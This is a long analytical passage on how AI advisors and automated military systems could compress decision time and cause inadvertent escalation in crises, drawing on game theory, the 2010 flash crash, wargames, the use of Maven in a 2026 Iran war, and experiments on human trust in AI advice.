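Faster advisors could fit more decision cycles, each running from observation to action, into a crisis. Suppose each cycle carries a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, and a = 3, so waiting is worthwhile only while the rival's total chance of attacking is no more than 50 per cent. Over thirteen days with one cycle a day, that chance is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 per cent. With four cycles a day, there are 52 cycles and it rises to about 65 per cent. Waiting is then no longer worthwhile, even though neither side makes more mistakes per decision.

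If an AI advisor also cut the chance of a mistake to 0.5 per cent per cycle, the total would fall back to 23 per cent. And if mistakes depend on how long forces stay on alert rather than how many decisions leaders make, extra cycles don't add to the risk. Most of the accidents in 1962 were of this second kind. For example, a pilot got lost near the North Pole, which didn't depend on how often ExComm met.

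Schelling did find that warning systems are one way for fears to multiply. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will respond on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear, so it also responds on weaker evidence.

Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. After each side first reacts to the other, both chances rise from 2 to 3 per cent. They rise to 3.5 per cent after the next reaction and eventually settle at 4. If attacks become faster, officers have less time to wait for a reading from a second sensor, and each side may react more strongly to the other. If each side adds 0.8 of the other's chance instead of half, both chances settle at 10 per cent.

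Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which would lower all these figures. But Schelling warned that some technical improvements in warning would lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms than before.

Leaders may respond to the shortage of time in ways that make it worse. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Tong Zhao of Princeton, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, thinks extreme time pressure may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. If each side relies on AI more because the other has become faster, both can keep speeding up even if neither wants a shorter crisis.

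### When moving first pays

In many crises, moving first gains little, and an AI advisor on the other side is then much less of a threat.

| Situation | What moving first gains | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles or aircraft at exposed bases | Destroys them before the rival can use them | Finds more of them, sooner |
| Seizing disputed territory | The rival must fight to reverse it | Speeds up planning, but also gives the defender earlier warning |
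| Cyber attack through a secret flaw | Uses the flaw before the rival repairs it | Finds flaws faster and repairs them faster |
| Submarines at sea on both sides | Very little | Raises the gain only if it can find the submarines |
| Two armies behind strong defences | Often less than nothing | Little, because attackers still have to cross the ground |

A government creates a fait accompli when it seizes territory and dares its rival to take it back. Khrushchev tried something similar by secretly building missile bases in Cuba. An AI advisor could help plan such a move in hours, but ships and soldiers would still take days to arrive, and the rival's AI could detect them on the way. The government making the move gains from AI only if AI speeds up its planning by more than it speeds up the rival's detection.

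Cyber operations have no such delay. An attacker that has found a way into a rival's command network may lose that access as soon as the rival updates its software. If the rival's AI repairs flaws every night, the attacker has a reason to act before the next repair. A government that discovers an intruder in its command network also has a reason to act quickly, because it can't tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to disable its forces just before an attack.

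It also matters how bad a war would be. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) concludes that expecting aggression makes a side more aggressive only when moving first brings a large advantage and conflict does little harm. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes a side hold back. This happens in the waiting game if both sides get −5, instead of 1, when they act at the same time. A leader who expects her rival to act would then rather wait and get 0 than act and get −5. As long as a is below 4, she never has a reason to act.

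If a were 5 in this game, where the losses are greater, she would act only if she thought her rival more than 83 per cent likely to wait. Because she would act out of confidence rather than fear, an AI advisor that wrongly assured her that the rival would back down would do more harm than one that exaggerated the threat.

First-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, so pre-emptive wars should be rare. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played both sides of simulated nuclear crises, and the side cast as the aggressor won 56 per cent of games. With only 21 games, that small edge could easily be chance.

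Even a first-strike advantage too small to cause a war can make a crisis harder to settle. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* showed that, under very broad conditions, two rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 15. Each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 35. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, each can expect 45 by attacking first. Only divisions between 45–55 and 55–45 would then be acceptable to both, and an advantage of more than 15 points would leave none. Negotiators would probably need longer to find one of the few remaining settlements, and faster forces would have left them less time.

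Faster wars can also take away the reassurance that outside help would provide. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the prospect of foreign intervention can support peace even if the intervention would come late, because it limits what the victim of a surprise attack stands to lose. This prospect works best in wars where the victim falls further behind as the fighting continues. If AI lets the attacker achieve in two days what used to take two weeks, mediators who arrive after a week can do little to limit the victim's losses. General Mirza had a similar worry about the next conflict between India and Pakistan.

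### Would good advisors recommend waiting?

A capable advisor would recognise all this and could explain to its leader that both sides get 4 if they wait and 1 if they act, and that the rival's advisor can see this too. Schelling assumed that two players will wait if both see that waiting is best for both of them. He thought this required only modest rationality. He allowed an exception when waiting is only slightly better than a surprise attack, and AI could create that situation by raising a.

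A leader who relies on this argument has to believe four things about the other side: its advisor is able to understand the situation, the advisor will finish its analysis in time, it will recommend waiting, and the rival leader will take the advice. If she is 90 per cent sure of each, given that the earlier ones hold, she is about 66 per cent sure that her rival will wait. That is enough at a = 3, where she needs 50 per cent, but just short of the 67 per cent she needs at a = 3.5.

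A leader may find the speed of her rival's AI advisor hardest to judge, because governments keep this information secret. If the rival's advisor is slower than hers, he may still be acting on his first reaction when she has to choose. If it is faster, he may have decided before her advisor has finished.

A leader can infer little about what the rival's advisor is recommending from what her own advisor recommends. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put two language models in the same role, advising a defence minister who is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating the weapons programme, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting it. This was a single peacetime scenario built as a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't predict what either model would recommend in a crisis. More capable advisors might agree more often, but a leader would need some reason to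 expect that.

A loyal advisor will not always recommend waiting either. At a = 3.5 and p = 60 per cent, waiting is worth 2.4 and acting is worth 2.5. An honest advisor would have to report that acting is worth more. A good one would add that the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and that a phone call to the rival might change those estimates. Above a = 4, two loyal advisors would both recommend acting, and both countries would be worse off than if they had waited.

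The best argument for delay is that leaders rarely have to make a final choice immediately. Suppose a = 3.5 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival will attack in the next hour. Acting now is worth 0.99 × 3.5 + 0.01 × 1, or about 3.48. If the leader waits, she will almost certainly still be able to act in an hour, and the two sides may have reached a settlement worth 4 by then. Waiting is better if the chance of a settlement in that hour is more than about 7 per cent. An advisor that repeated this comparison every hour could keep recommending delay, whereas a leader who saw only a choice between peace and war might not wait.

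If the rival's AI raises the chance of an attack in the next hour to 5 per cent, the chance of a settlement in that hour has to be about 28 per cent to justify waiting. Few negotiations move that quickly. Delaying is therefore good advice only if the rival is unlikely to attack soon, and the speed of its forces is part of what makes an early attack possible.

### Could they agree to pause?

The two advisors could also propose a joint pause, such as 24 hours without strikes or troop movements. When a is below 4, a leader who expects her rival to respect the pause does best by respecting it too. Schelling thought two players who understood the dangers and could check each other's understanding might reach an informal agreement that neither had a reason to break.

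A leader who intended to attack would offer the same pause. She would get *a* if her rival believed her and 1 if he didn't, so she wants him to believe her whatever she plans to do. Fearon counts this incentive to misrepresent among the main reasons rational states fail to reach agreements. A promise to pause is most useful when both sides are confused about each other's plans and least useful when one of them is tempted to attack.

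An agreement to pause in a crisis is also hard to verify. Schelling pointed out that neither side can observe the other's criteria for responding to a warning, including "how long one will wait to be 'sure'". With AI advisors, some of those criteria could be software settings, which a government could change in a minute without moving any aircraft. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that agreements hold only if breaking them brings a large penalty. In an ordinary dispute, other countries can punish a violation later, but a side that breaks a crisis pause with a successful surprise attack may have won before anyone can punish it.

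A pause may help one side more than the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, points out that a state in the lead may pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In a crisis, a government that needs 20 hours to analyse the situation gains a lot from a 24-hour pause. One that needs two hours gains less, and the slower side may suspect it of using the other 22 to prepare an attack.

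Leaders can make a promise to wait more believable by giving up some of their ability to attack by surprise, if the rival can see them do it. Schelling suggested that a richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same logic, a government with a much better AI warning system might gain by sharing some of what the system detects.

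### Better information and shared information

Leaders may also hurry because they can't see what the rival is doing, and AI could help them see it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her rival will wait. Her surveillance system detects preparations for 90 per cent of attacks, but also reports preparations 10 per cent of the time when the rival is waiting. If it reports nothing unusual, her estimate rises to about 93 per cent, which is enough to justify waiting at every value of a below 4 in the table of thresholds. If it reports preparations, her estimate falls to about 14 per cent, which is not enough at any value in the table. When the rival is peaceful, the system therefore reassures her 90 per cent of the time, but gives her a reason to attack in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

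Agahi expects AI to improve how governments verify warnings, which would make that tenth case rarer. But the rival also has to know that the leader is reassured. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result holds even when each side's private information is almost perfect, because each still has to guess what the other has seen. If both governments looked at the same satellite pictures, and both knew it, they would have much less to guess. Few governments would share such pictures during a crisis, because the pictures also reveal what the sender can see and could therefore hit.

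Faster forces also make reassuring intelligence go out of date sooner. If the rival needs two days to prepare an attack, a picture of quiet bases at noon on Monday is reassuring until noon on Wednesday. If it needs two hours, the picture is reassuring only until 2 p.m. on Monday. The leader then needs new pictures all afternoon, and her advisor has to interpret each one correctly.

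## What happens when each side's responses also run at machine speed?

A government whose rival can attack within two hours may not want to consult its leader about every movement on the other side. It can let software both watch the rival and respond. If both governments do this, their systems may exchange several moves before either leader hears about the first.

### Four ways to divide the work

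How much a leader gets to deliberate depends on what she has handed over. ExComm had agreed in advance to bomb, with Kennedy's permission, any site that shot down a U-2, but he held back when a Soviet crew did so on 27 October 1962. If an AI system had handled the response, the day could have gone in four ways:

| Arrangement | What happens after the shootdown | When Kennedy deliberates |
|---|---|---|
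| AI analyses and people decide | The system identifies the missile site and lists possible responses | Afterwards, for as long as he likes |
| AI recommends and people approve under a time limit | It recommends bombing the site and asks for an answer within ten minutes | Afterwards, for ten minutes at most |
| AI acts unless stopped | It sends the bombers, and Kennedy can recall them | Only if he hears about it in time |
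| AI acts under pre-delegation | It has the site bombed as soon as it identifies it | Days earlier, when he approves the rule |

Military writers say that people are "in the loop" if they make the final decision, "on the loop" if they supervise a machine that acts by itself, and "out of the loop" if the machine decides alone. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, explains these terms in a 2020 article on autonomous weapons. By this definition, Kennedy is in the loop whether he has all night or ten minutes to decide. With a time limit, it also matters what happens if he doesn't answer, because a system that then goes ahead is in effect acting unless he stops it.

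Pre-delegation lets leaders deliberate for as long as they like, but only beforehand. ExComm agreed on its rule before Khrushchev wrote to offer a settlement. A system that applied the rule on Saturday would have had the site bombed regardless of the letter that arrived on Friday.

Armed forces already use the faster arrangements where people would be too slow. A system that protects a vehicle from anti-tank rockets has to fire by itself. A warship's missile defences can also do so, though the crew may be able to intervene. The foundation expects defences against cyber and electronic attacks to operate without people. It classes systems that advise commanders as slower ones, in which people can still decide. A country could use all of these at once, so a president might spend a week considering a blockade while ships in the same crisis fired automatically.

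### How two automated systems could escalate

Suppose that two rivals have automated drones and air defences along a disputed border, and that every response takes five seconds:

1. A drone from the first country drifts across the border because of a navigation fault.
2. The second country's air defence system points its targeting radar at the drone.
3. The first country's system treats the radar as a sign that a missile will follow, and jams it.
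4. The second country's system treats the jamming as the start of an air raid and fires at the aircraft doing it.
5. The first country's system fires at the launcher.

Twenty seconds after the drone crossed the border, the two countries are shooting at each other, and the officers on duty are still reading the first alert. A careful commander might have approved each of these rules. But each system classified the other side's reaction to its last move as a new threat, and nobody had time to ask why the other side had reacted. This is inadvertent escalation, because neither leader intended any of it.

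Whether such an exchange grows or dies away depends on how strongly each system responds. Let k be the strength of a response divided by the strength of the move it answers. After n responses:

**Strength of the latest response = kⁿ × strength of the first move**

If each response is 0.8 times as strong as the move before it (k = 0.8), the twelfth is only about 7 per cent as strong as the first move, whereas at k = 1.2 it is almost nine times as strong. Speed doesn't change k, but it determines how many responses occur before somebody can intervene. A leader has half a day before the twelfth response if they come hourly, but only a minute if they come every five seconds. Speed is therefore most dangerous when each system responds slightly more strongly than the move it is answering.

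### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have triggered each other like this in financial markets. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is the official account of the best-known case, written by the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

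Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. Offers to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund sold them all in 20 minutes, though it had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

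The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding many contracts for long.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-Mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more; the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
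| 2:45:28 | With offers to buy below 1 per cent of the morning's level, the exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund's program and the high-frequency traders affected each other through trading volume. The traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. Under its 9 per cent rule, the program would have had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to 27,000 trades, although the traders had taken on only about 200 contracts.

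This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-Mini trading that day with the three days before in *The Flash Crash*, and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices collapsed. The same behaviour had caused no crash on the earlier days, when no one was selling so much so quickly.

The exchange's five-second pause worked without giving people time to think. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The fund's program therefore had no new volume to respond to. Some of the selling pressure eased, and more buyers appeared. The program kept selling until about 2:51, but by then prices were rising.

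Many trading firms also had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. The pauses gave people time to think, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With few buyers or sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Stopping everyone at once had helped the E-Mini recover, but firms that stopped separately left other traders with few others to trade with.

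### Where the comparison with war fails

The term "flash war" comes from the name of this event, the flash crash. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the new risks that analysts expect from military AI.

A war would lack much of what ended the crash. No institution can stop two armies at once, as the exchange could stop every trader. When prices fell too far, investors could profit by buying, which helped prices recover. A border clash has no such built-in correction, and people who have lost soldiers may want revenge. Governments also couldn't undo missile strikes the way the exchanges, after the market closed, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

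Other differences reduce the danger in war. Computers can trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but a missile battery runs out of missiles and aircraft take time to arrive. Traders in the E-Mini couldn't see who was on the other side of a trade, whereas two governments usually know who they are fighting and can phone each other. The comparison with markets is closest in cyber and electronic warfare, where a side can respond without moving aircraft or missiles.

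### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. China, the United States and America's allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems, and China had a central AI system to support its decisions.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The US and Japanese forces sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew. The American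 side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In RAND's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans were puzzled by a blockade that an AI had planned, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk. When the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic, China only watched.

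The United States and Japan mostly let people make decisions and put machines at risk. RAND thought this combination made escalation less likely, because people could intervene and losing a machine is less painful than losing a crew. China relied more on machines for decisions while putting people at risk, which RAND considered far more dangerous. But the safer approach left the United States and Japan reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government that fears being in that position may delegate more decisions to machines even if it understands the danger.

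RAND called its report exploratory, and other players might have made different choices. One game about conventional war can't show how often speed would cause escalation, or whether leaders would behave the same way if nuclear weapons were involved.

### Advisors that react to each other

AI advisors that control no weapons could also cause escalation. Suppose a leader's generative AI advisor writes and illustrates detailed scenarios of what a rival will do next, and estimates a 20 per cent chance that he is preparing an attack. She disperses her aircraft as a precaution. The rival's advisor reports that this looks like preparation for a first strike, so he puts his missiles on alert. Her advisor treats the alert as further evidence and raises its estimate, and she takes another precaution. A leader approves every step, but both leaders are responding partly to the effects of their own earlier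 decisions.

The estimate rises less if her advisor takes this into account. Suppose a rival planning an attack would put his missiles on alert 90 per cent of the time. A rival with no such plan would normally do so 10 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the time after seeing her aircraft disperse.

| How the advisor treats the alert | Calculation | New estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the dispersal of her own aircraft | 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1) | 69% |
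| Allows for the dispersal | 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8) | 22% |

The 0.18 is 0.2 × 0.9, the chance that the rival is planning an attack and puts its missiles on alert. A capable advisor would account for the dispersal only if someone had told it what its own side had done. Armed forces keep some operations secret even from most of their own government.

A leader may also take a vivid simulation more seriously than its probability warrants, especially if she has seen many similar ones. AI models learn about war from writing that concentrates on escalation, since defused crises leave less to study. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties, and analysts who knew the context recognised the restraint. A system that classified it only as an attack on an American base could have missed that restraint.

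The evidence for such a feedback loop is still weak because the crises used to illustrate it are fictional. A good advisor might also counteract the loop by pointing out signs of restraint that a frightened leader had overlooked.

### How fast operations have become

AI has already sped up warfare. When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which averages about 340 a day.

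Other comparisons show very different gains. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The biggest gains seem to be in preparation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

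Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. If he is right, each target took less than a thousandth of the labour it took in 2003. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon would comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

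Cooper said that AI could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported, but the promise doesn't cover how long they have for each decision. Newsmax reported a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. A single team checking them one after another around the clock would have had three to five minutes for each. Several teams could have worked in parallel, and staff may have studied many of the targets beforehand, so the actual checks could have been much longer.

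Defense One (2026) describes some of the steps before a strike: a specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer explains the consequences to the commander, and other staff turn the list into a plan and then into orders. It argues that the strike on the school in Minab indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check these steps. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was still investigating at the end of March whether Maven had played a role in that strike.

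When one side acts faster, the other can also have less time to respond. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* cites military sources who told The Washington Post that AI was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that Iran also used AI for tracking and targeting. Its forces tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. This cycle went on for months, and one military analysis called it a "90-second war".

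We can infer little about how fast heads of government decide from the evidence of faster targeting and planning. President Trump gave the order to attack Iran, and Singer notes that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to the AI decision-making that researchers fear. Faster strikes also did not bring a quick victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first attack. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A leader who makes this mistake in a crisis will overestimate what she can gain by striking early.

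### Would a leader hand over the decision?

Singer thinks no government is likely to let an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish anyone who proposed it. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

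American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither would have considered giving AI that authority. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. None involved nuclear decisions, although a secret project might not appear in published requests. He also argues that nuclear forces need AI's speed less because their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

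There is no public evidence that any nuclear power has given an AI the authority to launch. Singer is less convincing when he suggests that leaders would also be very unlikely to ask an AI for advice about a nuclear strike. A president who would never let software decide might still rely on a briefing that software helped prepare, and American commanders already want AI to do some of that preparation.

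Singer does worry about machine speed in weapons. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target, can get much closer than ordinary missiles before defenders detect them. He says this could cut the time for a nuclear decision from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. His estimate may be too low for a country with early-warning satellites, which can still detect the rocket's hot plume at launch. But radar would still confirm the attack later than it would for an ordinary missile.

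### When machines fight before leaders meet

A fast exchange may leave leaders with fewer choices even if they keep all the major decisions for themselves. Suppose the two leaders in the border example meet their advisers an hour after the exchange. They may have as long as before to decide what to do next, but the launcher has been destroyed and its crew may be dead. If the public already knows, doing nothing may look weak. Each side's records also show its own system responding to a threat, so both leaders may believe that the other side started the exchange.

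An exchange can also make waiting more dangerous. If automated cyber attacks disable a country's warning radars, its leader can no longer check whether a larger attack is coming. She may decide to act while her forces can still receive orders, even if nobody has died.

As RAND suggested, leaders might be freer to hold back when they have lost only machines. Leaders can also hold back after people have died, as Kennedy did after Major Anderson's death and India and Pakistan eventually did in May 2025.

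Leaders who agree to stop must still get the order to their forces. If reaching every unit takes ten minutes, systems that respond every five seconds could make another 120 moves in that time, provided their weapons last. The side that stops first may also be attacked by systems that haven't yet received the order, so each leader has a reason to wait for the other to stop.

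## Do people decide faster when an AI advises them?

Leaders may not use all the time they have to decide. A cabinet with 116 hours to respond to a rival's missile base could accept its AI advisor's recommendation in the first hour, or spend most of the time arguing about whether to believe it. Experts, cadets and members of the public have worked through imagined crises or military tasks in studies that provide evidence on which is more likely.

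### A blockade of Taiwan with an imaginary assistant

American commanders expect AI to speed up decisions, but a group of experts who talked through a crisis expected it to slow them down. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. They asked technology and regional specialists how the US government should respond to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, then offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

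The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, because they could not interpret its recommendations without knowing why it made them. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the meeting. The group needed time to decide how far to trust the system.

Chivvis and Kavanagh add that AI systems produce data as well as sorting it, so they can raise as many questions as they answer. Officials would also have to authenticate more material from outside. Workshop participants considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Checking the video would lengthen analysis (A). Meanwhile, members of Congress who had seen it might demand a tougher response, which could shorten the crisis window (W). Proof that the video was fake might come too late to calm the public.

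This was expert judgement about a hypothetical assistant, and the workshop had no comparison group without one. The experts were also new to the system. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and earlier experience with an AI system could determine whether it helps. A president who had used the same advisor every day for two years would already have asked many of the experts' questions. She would spend less time on them in a crisis, but she might also have stopped asking such questions when they were still needed.

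Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI assistant could criticise the preferred plan or propose options nobody had considered, which would take time to discuss but might improve the decision. They also warn that slower decisions could leave the United States reacting to its adversary's moves.

### What a rival's AI changed in the CSIS games

In early 2023, CSIS ran an experiment on a different question, using two tabletop exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both states had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's.

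In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who didn't in the kinds of response they chose or in how much pressure they put on Purple. In the third round, Purple used conventional weapons to attack Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases. The players who did not know about Purple's AI then chose significantly stronger conventional responses, while the others kept their strikes limited.

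CSIS takes the first result as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises escalate. But the games provide little evidence about whether an AI advisor speeds up decisions, because the players didn't have one. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI but not how long they had to decide. Purple was scripted to escalate no matter what the players did, so nobody could find out whether patience would have worked. Every player also faced a rival with some AI, so the games don't show how people would have treated a rival without any.

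The sample was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. If each group had about 15 players, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large, such as 30 per cent of one group choosing an option and 80 per cent of the other. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and AI affected none of them, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one being significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

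The group of players that knew less about Purple's AI wanted more contact with Purple's leaders and was willing to slow operations to make room for diplomacy. Some players in the other group considered attacking the part of Purple's network that supports its decisions, because this might slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Such an attack would be dangerous, because Purple's leaders might take the loss of their analysis as the start of a larger attack, and some players worried that AI systems cut off from new information would give worse advice.

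People may also judge a rival's mistakes more harshly if AI is involved. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that used a scenario in which an adversary's weapon accidentally killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operated it.

### A false warning about North Korea

*AI-nuclear integration*, which summarises an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which people received, or thought they received, AI advice. The 113 participants went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they read 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decided whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each crisis, or about four seconds per indicator.

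Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military material, but the experimenter had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

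| Group | AI's record in the first four crises | Share who launched in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | No obvious failure | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | One plainly excessive warning | 9.1% |

The reliable AI also raised participants' own estimates of the danger, even though they could see all the evidence behind its assessment. People who had watched the AI fail once behaved much like those who had no AI.

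The groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean that 11 people launched on the reliable AI's advice and 3 launched without any AI. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group that received the same false warning from a person. Participants might have trusted any advisor that had done well four times in a row.

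Trusting a reliable AI advisor can be reasonable, because it would usually be right about false alarms. In a false alarm, 8.8 per cent of people launch without AI, and 31.4 per cent launch when the AI wrongly confirms the alarm. If nobody launched when the AI correctly called the alarm false, an AI that wrongly confirmed fewer than 28 per cent of false alarms (8.8 ÷ 31.4) would prevent more launches than it caused. If correct reassurance only halved launches, to 4.4 per cent, that limit would fall to about 16 per cent.

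The experiment tested only a false warning, so it can't show whether the participants who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored a true one.

### Cadets under a ten-second limit

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The cadets had to use the taper of an aircraft's wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Each round had a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, a cadet usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer.

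Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent.

Those shares count all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the advisor as extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

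Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, so the cadets had more time to get used to AI. A cadet identifying aircraft is also in a very different position from a president deciding whether to go to war.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring one's own judgement to a machine's even when the machine is more reliable. The figure probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. For cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier trials in which they got AI advice. Those 516 therefore seem to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who kept that answer were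 counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

People under pressure sometimes reject good advice from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

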